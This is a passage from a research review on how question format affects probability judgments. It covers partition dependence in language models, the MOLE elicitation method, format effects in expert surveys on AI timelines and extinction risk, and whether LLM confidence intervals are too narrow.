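Noh and colleagues took 1,050 questions, each with three to six options, and merged options at random to create 3,427 merged options. They compared the probability that a model gave each merged option with the sum of the probabilities it had originally given the options it combined. For a coherent model, the two would always be equal. The smallest model, with 0.85 billion parameters, gave merged options an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum. The largest, with 26 billion, gave them an average of 5.4 points less.

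Their other main measure is half the total absolute difference, across all the answers, between the new probabilities and the ones that coherence requires. In the guitar example, the merged option should have received at least 98% and "center" at most 2%, but they received 31% and 69%. Each was off by at least 67 points, so the violation was at least 67 points. The smallest model's violation averaged 14.8 points over all the merged questions.

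In 31% of cases, that model gave the merged option a probability at least 5 points lower than that of its most probable member. The formula for human partition dependence can't produce this result. Merging two bins reduces their combined share of the equal split, but the merged bin still gets a larger share than either bin had alone, and the person's own belief in it is at least as high. The models seem to combine options differently. Noh and colleagues found that a kind of average of the members' strengths predicted a merged option's strength better than their sum did. If a model judges "A or B" by averaging a good answer with a bad one, adding the bad one will lower the probability.

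Further training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy from 61% to 67% but increased the violation from 14.8 to 19.3. Noh and colleagues reduced the violation to 5.8 by training the model on regrouped versions of each question, with target probabilities that added up correctly. In several models that write text about images, the violation was between 21.7 and 23.8, though much of it came from sensitivity to the order of the options.

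Order also matters in text-only models. In the updated version of *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, a paper first posted in 2024, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues tested ten models available in late 2025. They described a choice between outcomes labeled A, B and so on, and stated that all were equally likely. They then measured the probability that each model gave to the token "A" as the outcome.

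| Number of outcomes | Correct probability of "A" | Average of ten models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 86% | 72%, 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 36%, 91% |
| 6 | 17% | 43% | 24%, 79% |

The probability of "A" fell too slowly as the number of outcomes grew. It was 1.7 times the correct value with two outcomes and 2.6 times with six. The meaning of a label could also matter. One model favored "Left" over "Right" regardless of their order, but with "Heads" and "Tails" it favored the one that the prompt mentioned first.

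These models were far from an equal split even when it was correct, while people stay too close to one when they have reason to depart from it. But the two results are not direct opposites, because Mondal and colleagues measured how a model continues a text, not the probabilities it states when asked. The outcomes were also equally likely, so a model with the human bias would have scored perfectly.

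When options are merged, people and models do err in the same direction, giving the whole a lower probability than the sum of its parts. Noh and colleagues cite two other studies that found failures of additivity in decision models, one with yes/no questions about text and the other with labels arranged in a hierarchy. But categories have no natural order or width, so these results cannot show whether a language model's forecast of a number would shift or stretch with the bins. To test this, a researcher could easily adapt the inflation experiment by giving a model the same facts and question each time, changing only the bin boundaries, and comparing the probabilities it states for a range that all the versions share.

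## Does a series of more-or-less comparisons give better ranges?

*More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh, Lee and Begg, 2008) introduced the MOLE method, which replaces bins and stated ranges with comparisons. The respondent repeatedly sees two possible values on a computer and chooses the one they think is closer to the truth. The computer then calculates a range from these choices. Oil and gas companies, whose investments depend on estimated ranges, supported the work.

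Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe the current procedure:

1. The analyst sets a starting range wide enough to contain any reasonable answer.
2. The computer draws two values at random from that range.
3. The respondent picks the value they think is closer to the truth and rates their confidence in the choice, from 50% (guessing) to 100% (certain).
4. If the respondent is certain, the computer removes every value closer to the rejected number, which means cutting the range at the midpoint of the pair. Any lower confidence leaves the range unchanged.
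5. The computer draws a new pair from what remains, and stops after ten pairs.

Whatever remains is the final range. Welsh and Begg treat it as a 100% interval, because the respondent has ruled out everything else.

Suppose a respondent is judging how many circles are on a screen, and the starting range is 0 to 400. Four rounds might go like this:

| Values shown | Answer | Remaining range | Best guess from this answer |
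|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 380 | 120, 100% sure | 0–250 | None |
| 100 and 200 | 200, 80% sure | 0–250 | 180 |
| 20 and 140 | 140, 100% sure | 80–250 | None |
| 150 and 230 | 150, 70% sure | 80–250 | 174 |

When the respondent isn't certain, MOLE places a best guess between the two values. If the respondent is 80% sure that 200 is closer than 100, the guess is 80% of the way from 100 to 200. The overall best guess is the average of these guesses, here 177.

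The 2008 version also built a probability distribution. When the respondent was certain of an answer, the program added a weight of 0.5 to every remaining value. When the respondent was less certain, it added the stated confidence to the values on the chosen side of the midpoint and one minus that confidence to the values on the other side. In this run, the totals are 1.9 for values between 80 and 150, 2.5 between 150 and 190, and 2.1 between 190 and 250. The program then subtracted 99% of the lowest total from each total and fitted a smooth curve.

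Before smoothing, that subtraction cuts the probability of fewer than 150 circles from 37% to 3%, although the respondent's second answer implied 20%. Welsh and colleagues called their way of building distributions "somewhat ad hoc". Welsh and Begg later suggested drawing a triangular distribution through the minimum, best guess and maximum, which would put the probability of fewer than 150 circles at 30%.

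### Why comparisons might help

MOLE is based on four ideas about judgment. The first is that people are reluctant to exclude values they would never have named themselves. For example, someone might think the lowest plausible number of circles is between 80 and 120. They may stop at 120, the first limit that seems reasonable, if they work outward from a best guess, but at 80 if they start with a very wide range and trim it.

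This fits the view that people narrow their ranges to be informative. *Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) found some support for that view among 49 people. Those who most disliked leaving questions open gave narrower ranges, while short-term memory, which matters in the sampling model, did not predict width. But a later study of 62 people, Marianne Clausen's honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, *Overconfidence and the MOLE* (2017), did not replicate the link between disliking open questions and giving narrower ranges.

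Averaging repeated estimates reduces error, even when they all come from one person. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed this in 2008, and found a much larger benefit when people waited three weeks before guessing again. MOLE presents a different pair of values each time, so respondents cannot just repeat their last answer.

Its designers also argue that relative judgments are easier than absolute ones. For example, people can sort weights into order very accurately but are poor at estimating how heavy each one is.

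Finally, considering many values should weaken anchoring, the influence of a number that someone saw earlier. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a supposedly random number, and then asked them to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or the anchor may bring similar values to mind. In either case, any one number should have less influence when there are ten varied pairs.

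### Counting circles

In the first experiment, 40 students judged displays of 100 to 300 circles, ten with MOLE and ten with each of three direct methods. In the simplest direct method, students gave a minimum and a maximum. In the second, they gave a best guess first. In the third, they could revise their range after seeing more extreme values that supposedly came from other participants.

Welsh and colleagues reported that MOLE ranges contained the true number 91% of the time, compared with 24% to 29% for the direct methods. In 2018, Welsh and Begg excluded five more students from the same experiment and put MOLE's coverage at about 85%. MOLE ranges were 264 circles wide on average, while those from the direct methods averaged 72 to 84.

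MOLE's best guesses had a correlation of 0.64 with the true number, while the direct ones were unrelated to it. Welsh and Begg suspected that students had found the direct tasks extremely difficult or were unmotivated. Low motivation seems likely, because people did much better when they gave direct ranges for similar displays in the next experiment. The first experiment therefore probably exaggerates MOLE's advantage.

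Welsh, Lee and Begg (2009), in *Repeated Judgments in Elicitation Tasks*, tested whether asking for a range ten times would work as well as MOLE. The results cover 36 people, who each judged one display with MOLE. They also gave ten ranges in a row for a second display, and ten for a third display that reappeared among 30 others. The researchers combined each set of ten into one range, from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum.

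| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average error of best guess | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ranges in a row, combined | 69% | 168 | 31% | 4 minutes |
| Ten ranges among other displays, combined | 89% | 333 | 24% | 17 minutes |
| MOLE | 91% | 289 | 22% | 3 minutes |

Single ranges contained the truth 46% of the time when people gave them in a row and 57% when other displays came in between. Much of the improvement in coverage was automatic, because combining ten ranges can only widen them. The best guesses improved little or not at all.

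With 36 people, the difference between 89% and 91% is about one person. Asking for a range repeatedly can therefore match MOLE's coverage if people don't give the same range each time. MOLE took far less time, but people spent most of the 17 minutes on the other 30 displays.

MOLE's best guesses did contain information about the displays. Someone who guessed 200 for every display would have had an average error of about 29%, assuming all numbers from 100 to 300 were equally likely. MOLE's error was 22%, while people who gave ten ranges in a row did slightly worse than the constant guess.

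### Facts and forecasts

Welsh and Begg then asked 60 people 15 general-knowledge questions, such as the area of Queensland. One group used MOLE, a second gave a minimum, maximum and best guess, and a third did the same as the second, then imagined their range was wrong and revised it. MOLE ranges contained the truth 72% of the time, compared with 37% and 39% for the other two groups. People were still overconfident about their MOLE ranges, giving them an 86% chance of being right.

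MOLE's best guesses also had a much lower mean error, at 86% of the true value against 200% and 1,199% for the other two methods, but this was because MOLE prevented wild guesses. Its median error was slightly higher, at 54% against 48% and 50%.

Every starting range contained the correct answer, so MOLE's final range missed it only when someone had ruled it out with complete certainty. Even a low rate of such mistakes causes many misses, because MOLE never restores a value it has removed. If people wrongly exclude the correct answer in 3.2% of comparisons, a series of ten comparisons will exclude it 28% of the time. MOLE limits the damage from overprecision to the answers that people mark as certain, rather than removing overprecision itself.

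Welsh and Begg (2015) first reported the most realistic test in *Reducing overconfidence in forecasting with repeated judgement elicitation*. In that test, 158 oil industry employees in the United States and Britain forecast share prices, commodity prices and local weather 7 and 28 days ahead. About 93% of MOLE ranges contained the outcome, compared with 75% of the ranges people stated directly.

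The researchers did not compare widths, because the starting ranges differed between people and questions. For American forecasts of the silver price, the starting range was too narrow, so some participants could not have captured the outcome, whatever they answered. Welsh and Begg left that question out of the American results and widened the range in Britain. This made the test of people's judgment fairer, but a full assessment of the method would count such failures, since an analyst who sets a range too narrow may not find out in time to correct it.

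### Does MOLE prevent anchoring?

The football study in Clausen's thesis tested anchoring directly. Its 62 participants predicted how many points Australian Football League teams would score in upcoming matches. Before some predictions, they said whether the score would be above or below an anchor between 20 and 300. *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* (Clausen and Welsh, 2018) reported that people's direct best guesses correlated with the anchors (0.27), while the best guesses from MOLE did not (0.02).

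However, MOLE's guesses were barely correlated with the true scores either, at 0.14 for questions with an anchor and zero for those without. Their average error was 44 to 46 points, compared with 35 to 40 for direct guesses.

The way MOLE calculates best guesses helps explain this. Each guess must lie between the two values shown, even if the respondent thinks both are far too high. If someone who expects 90 points sees 160 and 240 and is 90% sure that 160 is closer, MOLE records a guess of 168. Since the program drew its first values evenly from 0 to 300, such errors pull the average toward 150. The true scores averaged 88, direct guesses averaged 100 to 107, and MOLE's averaged about 123.

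The numbers in the tasks may also have acted as anchors. People who began with direct questions and no anchors gave an average best guess of 88, which matched the true average. Those who answered the same questions after other tasks averaged 104. MOLE may therefore protect people from the effect of one earlier number but still let the starting range influence their guesses. In the circle experiment, the first pair shown had no clear effect on the final guess, but that doesn't test whether the range as a whole had one.

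The anchors shifted best guesses but did not significantly change the width or coverage of the direct ranges, which suggests that anchoring did not cause the overprecision in this study.

### Where does the extra coverage come from?

A respondent who never claims to be certain will end up with the whole starting range. If the analyst chose that range well, it will contain the truth every time, even if the respondent knows nothing. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that the comparisons work.

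A useful benchmark for MOLE is a fixed range, as wide as MOLE's average range, that ignores the respondent's answers. In the first circle experiment, MOLE's ranges averaged 264 wide and contained the truth about 85% of the time. Trimming 68 from each end of the starting range gives a fixed range of the same width, 68 to 332, which would have contained the truth in every display. In the football study, MOLE's ranges averaged about 204 points wide and contained the true score 93% to 94% of the time. If the scores followed a bell curve, a fixed range of that width in the middle of the starting range would have contained about 95% of them.

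The starting range can therefore account for all of MOLE's coverage in these two experiments. This benchmark depends on the researchers' choice of starting range, which for the circles happened to be centered on the possible answers. MOLE's ranges could still be better than the ranges people state directly. In the first circle experiment, the direct ranges, judged as 90% intervals, would have had a worse interval score than MOLE's if both kinds of range missed by more than about 16 circles on average.

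Welsh and Begg tried to measure the effect of the starting range in the general-knowledge experiment. The range ran from zero to twice the true value for some questions and to five times the true value for others. MOLE's advantage was larger with the wider ranges, although narrower ones should have helped it more. But the two sets had different questions, and the wider-range set seems to have been harder, so Welsh and Begg called the result inconclusive.

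The comparison is fairer for questions whose answers are percentages, because everyone knew the answer was between 0 and 100. MOLE ranges contained the truth about 67% of the time and direct ranges about 50%. But people were also more confident in their MOLE ranges, so overconfidence was about the same, at 20 percentage points for MOLE and 18 and 25 for the other methods.

Asking more questions can only widen a range combined from repeated direct ranges, but it can only narrow a MOLE range. The width therefore depends partly on the choice to stop after ten pairs. It also depends on the rule for cutting the range. In the football study, an answer given with certainty removed only the values beyond the rejected number, instead of everything past the midpoint, which left wider ranges.

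The best evidence that the comparisons themselves help comes from differences between people. In the football study, people who followed the sport more closely had narrower MOLE ranges (correlations of −0.53 and −0.58), with no loss of coverage. The widths of direct ranges were not significantly related to how closely people followed the sport. MOLE's widths therefore reflected differences in knowledge that did not show up in the direct ranges, and neither a fixed range nor a wide starting range could explain this.

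No experiment has measured the effect of each part of MOLE separately. A researcher could do so, with people or language models, by giving every group the same starting range and number of questions. The only difference would be that some groups compare two values while others judge whether each value is possible. Scoring the resulting ranges for width and accuracy would show whether comparisons improve them.

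### Who has tested it, and what does it cost?

Matthew Welsh, one of MOLE's designers, took part in all the published experiments described here. He also supervised Clausen's thesis, so it is not an independent test, though it does report unfavorable results, including MOLE's poor best guesses. The papers and thesis cover only five experiments in all, because Welsh and Begg's 2018 paper reanalyzes three earlier experiments and adds one, and Clausen and Welsh's paper uses part of the thesis data.

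Thomas, Pesonen and Corander (2020) describe a related method in *Probabilistic elicitation of expert knowledge through assessment of computer simulations*. They asked people which of two simulated results looked more realistic, or whether a single result looked realistic, and built a belief distribution from the answers. They tried the method on judgments of how votes divide between parties in the United States and Norway. Comparisons can therefore produce a distribution without anyone stating a number, but they did not test MOLE's rules for cutting a range.

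MOLE takes more effort than a single direct range. In the general-knowledge experiment, it took an average of 90 seconds per question, compared with 39 for a minimum, maximum and best guess, and 54 when people also revised their range. People make ten choices and ten confidence ratings for each quantity, compared with nine probabilities in the Pittsburgh version of SPIES. Some participants lost patience. In the first circle experiment, Welsh and colleagues excluded 20 trials, 18 of which contained nonsensical MOLE answers that suggested random clicking.

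An analyst who needs a 90% interval must also convert MOLE's "100%" range. In the four-round example, the triangular distribution turns 80–250 into about 109–225. None of the experiments measured how often such converted intervals contain the truth, but they must do so less often than the full ranges, which contained it only 72% of the time for general knowledge. Welsh and Begg suggest using MOLE first to narrow the range of possible values and then having the respondent spread probability over the remaining values with SPIES, which would avoid the conversion.

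## How much do people's forecasts about AI depend on how the question is put?

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators have repeatedly asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various milestones. They randomly split respondents between two question formats. Half give three quantiles, the numbers of years after which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The rest answer a fixed-value question in which the value is a date, giving the probability that the milestone will have happened within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50.

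Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first round, which drew 352 responses, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They called the two formats logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on the same cumulative curve. But people who gave probabilities generally seemed to expect slower progress than people who gave years.

The median answers allow a direct check. The main milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Among people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years. Half of them therefore thought the chance within 40 years was at least 50%, so the median probability for 40 years should also have been 50%. The other group's median was 30%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives enough figures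 to repeat the comparison for several occupations:

| What machines can do | Years ahead | Median chance, from people who gave years | Median chance, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver's job | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon's job | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 50% | 10% |
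| Every task (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |

In forecasts about truck drivers, the groups agreed on the center but not on the spread. The group that gave years gave a long delay a lower chance, much as people usually give ranges that are too narrow. In forecasts about AI researchers, the groups differed across the whole forecast. The group that gave years put a 10% chance at 25 years, and the group that gave probabilities put it at 50 years.

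### The gap in later surveys

The difference appeared again in the next two rounds, in 2022 with 738 respondents (Grace, 2022, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*) and in 2023 with 2,778 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Survey | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI, from people who gave years | From people who gave probabilities | Combined |
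|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 46 | 37 |
| 2023 | 17 | 34 | 24 |

The gap was 17 years both times. Both groups' forecasts shortened by 12 years between the surveys, so the shift toward earlier dates doesn't depend on the format. But anyone who compared the 2022 group that gave years with the 2023 group that gave probabilities would have concluded that researchers' forecasts had lengthened from 29 years to 34.

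An apparent change in opinion can also depend on who answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used both formats and resurveyed some participants from 2016. Their forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the cross-sectional samples, which did not follow the same people over time, it moved only from 2058 to 2060. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon.

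#### How the researchers combined the formats

Grace and colleagues had no evidence about which format was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. They fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible type of curve for quantities that cannot be negative, to each person's three answers. They then averaged everyone's curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls this average an equal mixture of the individual distributions.

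The combined forecast falls between two sets of answers that disagree, and few readers of a headline such as "50% by 2047" would know that. Averaging also widens the combined curve, because the curve then reflects the gap between formats as well as people's uncertainty about AI.

Curve-fitting could explain some of the gap in the fitted dates. In 2016, the median probability of HLMI within 40 years was 30%, so most people in that group gave no date by which they thought HLMI was at least 50% likely, and that date had to come from the fitted curve. However, the medians in the 2016 table also differ, and they involve no curve-fitting.

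Nobody has established why people answer differently, but the wording of the questions in AI Impacts (2022) suggests one possible reason. One group read "How many years until you expect" a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI, which seems to assume that it will arrive eventually. A few of them wrote "never", but the other group could express the same doubt by giving low probabilities.

Some people may also misread the question about probabilities. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers, about 3% of the total, because the probabilities fell as the deadline got later. This is impossible, since anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Some of these answers added up to 100%, as if people were dividing the probability among separate periods. Someone who made this mistake and expected a 10% chance in the first decade and 20% in the second would answer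 "10%, 20%" instead of "10%, 30%". That answer would not be discarded, because its probabilities rise, but it would make the forecast later than the person intended.

### Every task or every job

Forecasts depended more on how the milestone was described than on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. Some respondents forecast "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task, as HLMI requires, should also be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it many decades later.

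| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These forecasts combine both formats, so the choice between years and probabilities cannot explain the gap. But the questions also describe the event in different words, so the gap is not strictly a format effect. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, people forecast when four specific jobs would be automated and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons or AI researchers may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid.

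Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested further explanations in an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Respondents may also have forecast when employers would replace workers, although both questions asked only what would be feasible. A survey could separate these explanations by changing one feature at a time, for example by asking about every occupation without first giving the list of jobs.

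The forecast for a single occupation also conflicted with the forecast for HLMI. Among people who gave years in 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automating AI research was 50 years away, compared with 40 years for machines that could do every task. Different people may have answered the two questions, so they did not necessarily contradict themselves. But random groups from the same population should not expect the automation of AI research to come later than HLMI if they understood the milestones as the researchers defined them.

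#### Extinction from AI, or from losing control of it

The surveys also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked other respondents for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median there was 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The medians were the same in 2022 and 2023, but the 2022 comparison involved only about 150 people per question.

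The medians exaggerate this difference. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of people gave at least 10% for the broad question and 51% did so for the narrow one. The averages were 16% and 19%.

### A percentage or one in a million

The largest known effect of this kind involves very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for its 2023 report on existential risk. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%.

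In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample for the odds of human extinction in the form "1 in X", after showing them the odds of some unlikely events, such as a lightning strike. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median answer was 1 in 15 million, compared with 5% when the question asked for a percentage, which is 750,000 times as high. Among 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530.

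When people answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 2%. Grace and colleagues report that answers from the two methods differed by a factor of almost a million for this risk too. Differences between groups of forecasters are much smaller. In FRI's forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, about eight times the 0.38% given by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

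FRI's follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and also gave people examples. Percentages may push answers up, because someone who thinks only in whole percentages cannot go below 1% without answering zero. The examples may push answers down by suggesting that extinction belongs among extremely rare events. One commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* expected the examples to matter more, while another thought odds alone would produce much of the drop, because people mostly meet odds when they think about long shots such as winning the lottery. Testing percentages with examples, and odds without them, would show which change mattered more.

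It is also unclear how much the format would affect experts. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one commenter argued that most of the experts already had views on these risks, and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than the public. Another agreed but pointed out that the effect could be far smaller and still matter. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000 instead of 750,000, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 330,000.

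One finding by Grace and colleagues points the other way. AI researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, even though they presumably had more practice reasoning about unlikely events. But people who already consider a danger serious are likely to spend more time thinking about it, so the finding is weak evidence of how the same researchers would have answered in odds.

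### Recent expert panels

FRI has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. In one early question, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

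FRI first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argues that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and another critic made the same objection. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, the first as an exact prediction and the second as an average. But the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. FRI corrected its wording in December 2025.

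The post also criticized the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. The post argued that this left no suitable option for people who expected little progress, and that it could influence everyone else's sense of what "slow" means. Partition dependence is another concern, because a fourth scenario with almost no progress would probably have drawn votes from the other three.

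One of the FRI report's authors replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario already described the present. Asking about the panel's future vote also lets FRI reward accurate forecasts on a question that would otherwise have no clear answer. The same author said that LEAP includes experiments on framing and that the results will follow. Nobody can tell how much these three scenarios affected the answers until a survey compares several versions of the question.

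LEAP allows comparisons over time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time the panel returned to a question from its opening survey. Keeping the same wording removes one possible reason for the answers to change, though any bias in the original question remains.

### When nobody knows the outcome

The AI Impacts surveys assigned the two formats at random, so both groups should have held much the same beliefs before they saw the questions. The gap between their answers therefore shows that at least one format recorded those beliefs inaccurately, or that many respondents had no settled forecast. It does not show which format produced the more accurate dates. Grace and colleagues treat such effects as evidence that even the combined forecasts may not be a good guide to what will happen.

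Averaging the forecasts from the two formats protects against choosing the worse one, but their errors offset each other only if the true date lies between them. In the 2023 survey, that range is roughly 17 to 34 years after the survey. If HLMI arrived after 10 years, both formats' central forecasts would be too late, and the combined forecast would be worse than the one from people who gave years. The earlier evidence that people judge given values better than they produce ranges doesn't show which format is more accurate here, because it mostly concerns how much uncertainty people express, and in these surveys the central forecast also changes.

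Comparisons between groups can depend less on the question's format than the forecasts themselves do. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public predicted others' forecasts about AI having subjective experience, giving either probabilities for fixed dates or dates for fixed probabilities. AI researchers expected the public to give earlier dates than their fellow researchers would (medians of 2040 and about 2050) and higher probabilities (averages of 53% and 44%). Members of the public expected the opposite in both formats, with AI researchers giving the earlier dates and higher probabilities.

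Outcomes can eventually show which forecasts were better. LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI system would reach 33% accuracy on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although later sets of problems may be harder. The experts apparently underestimated progress, but one result cannot show whether a different question would have produced a better forecast.

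The 2016 survey offers a broader test, because it used both formats for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. The ten-year period respondents considered ended in mid-2026, so researchers could now check how many of the milestones AI had reached and compare the accuracy of the two formats. But all 32 depended on the same decade of AI research. If progress was faster than most people expected, the format that produced earlier dates would score better on nearly every milestone, but it might do worse in a slower decade.

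## Are the ranges that language models produce too narrow?

Researchers can check a language model's ranges against hundreds of known answers at once, whereas most forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can't be scored yet. Epstein and colleagues did this with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad, a student competition. Each question asks for a rough estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is a power of ten (in this case 10¹³). The researchers used 500 questions to tune their corrections and the other 500 to test the models. They chose small, cheap models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model (Grok 3 mini in the paper's text, but Grok 4 Fast in its results).

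On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the correct answer about 65% of the time, and their 90%, 95% and 99.8% intervals did so about as often. Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key, since some answers, such as the weight of all the ants on Earth, are themselves estimates. But such errors cannot explain why the 99% intervals contained the answer little more often than the 90% intervals.

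Epstein and colleagues also changed the format for GPT-4o mini. They asked for a single whole number, the exponent, and read the probabilities the model gave to the 20 most likely first tokens. They collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability reached the requested level, then used the lowest and highest as the ends of the interval.

| Requested level | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated range | Interval score, token probabilities |
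|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities brought coverage much closer to the requested level, but at 90% they made the interval score worse (lower is better). The intervals were evidently much wider, probably in part because each one stretches to the farthest number collected, so a stray token can lengthen it by many powers of ten. The penalty for extra width is the same at every level, but each unit by which an interval misses adds 20 points at 90% and 200 points at 99%. The wider intervals therefore improved the score only at the higher levels.

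The two methods differed in more than format. A model giving a range could reason briefly before answering, in a reply of up to 256 tokens, while the token probabilities came from the very start of a reply that contained only a number. The experiment shows that GPT-4o mini's stated ranges left out possibilities to which its token probabilities gave some weight, but not how much of that gap came from asking for a range.

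### Does the model see only part of its own distribution?

Epstein and colleagues explain the stuck coverage with a "perception tunnel". In their account, a model has a full distribution for the answer, but each time someone asks, it draws on only one continuous slice, which starts at a random place and holds a share β of the probability. The model then reports a correct interval for that slice, as if it were the whole distribution.

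If β is 0.65, for example, the slice might run from the 20% quantile of the full distribution to the 85% quantile. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the slice at each end, or 3.25 percentage points of the full distribution. It therefore runs from the 23.25% quantile to the 81.75% quantile and holds 58.5% of the probability. In general, for a slice that starts at I and an interval that should leave out α,

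coverage = [I + β(1 − α/2)] − [I + βα/2] = β(1 − α)

If the full distribution is well calibrated, coverage is β times the requested level, because the starting point cancels out. With β = 0.65, the theory predicts coverage of about 59%, 62% and 64% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. GPT-4o mini's stated ranges reached 63%, 59% and 64%. With 500 questions, chance alone could move each figure by about four points, so the fit is reasonable. But the results would fit equally well if the model gave the same range whatever the requested level, and that range contained the right answer 62% of the time.

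Lower levels separate the two ideas. Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini for intervals at five levels from 60% to 95%. Their nearly 7,000 questions covered finance, medicine and general knowledge, and each model answered every question five times at each level. If β times the requested level gives the coverage, then GPT-4o mini's coverage at 95% fixes what it should be at 60%:

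| Questions | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 60%, predicted by the theory | Coverage at 60%, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67% | 42% | 69% |
| Medicine | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| Finance | 21% | 13% | 17% |

On general knowledge and medical questions, the model's ranges contained the truth just as often when it was asked for 60% confidence as when it was asked for more. The theory cannot explain this, because a model limited to a slice should still give a narrower range within that slice when asked for less confidence.

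The theory also implies that repeated answers should differ, since each one comes from a different slice. Epstein and colleagues proved that, if the theory is right and an analyst asks many times, the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends converge on the 90% interval of the full distribution, whatever β is. Bahaj and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They combined three of GPT-4o mini's answers into one range, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. At the 95% level, the theory predicts that this range will contain the truth 82% of the time for general knowledge, 79% for medicine and 60% for finance. It did so 76%, 71% and 36% of the time, so the model's answers apparently resembled each other more than random slices would.

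### From no response to too little

Bahaj and colleagues based their claim that the models ignore the requested level partly on the correlation between interval width and requested level, which was within 0.02 of zero in every test. This is weak evidence, because the true answers ran from below zero to nearly ten trillion, and such differences in scale would hide even a large widening of the intervals. The flat coverage is much better evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage was also flat, at 59% for general knowledge at the 95% level and 60% at the 60% level.

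Relative to the size of the numbers, the ranges were widest for finance, where the models did worst, and narrowest for general knowledge. The models therefore seem to have had some information about how uncertain their answers were, but the percentage in the prompt did not affect how they used it. The finance results probably exaggerate the problem, because those questions come from company reports and the prompts, as described, did not include the reports. Even so, a model without the report should give a very wide range.

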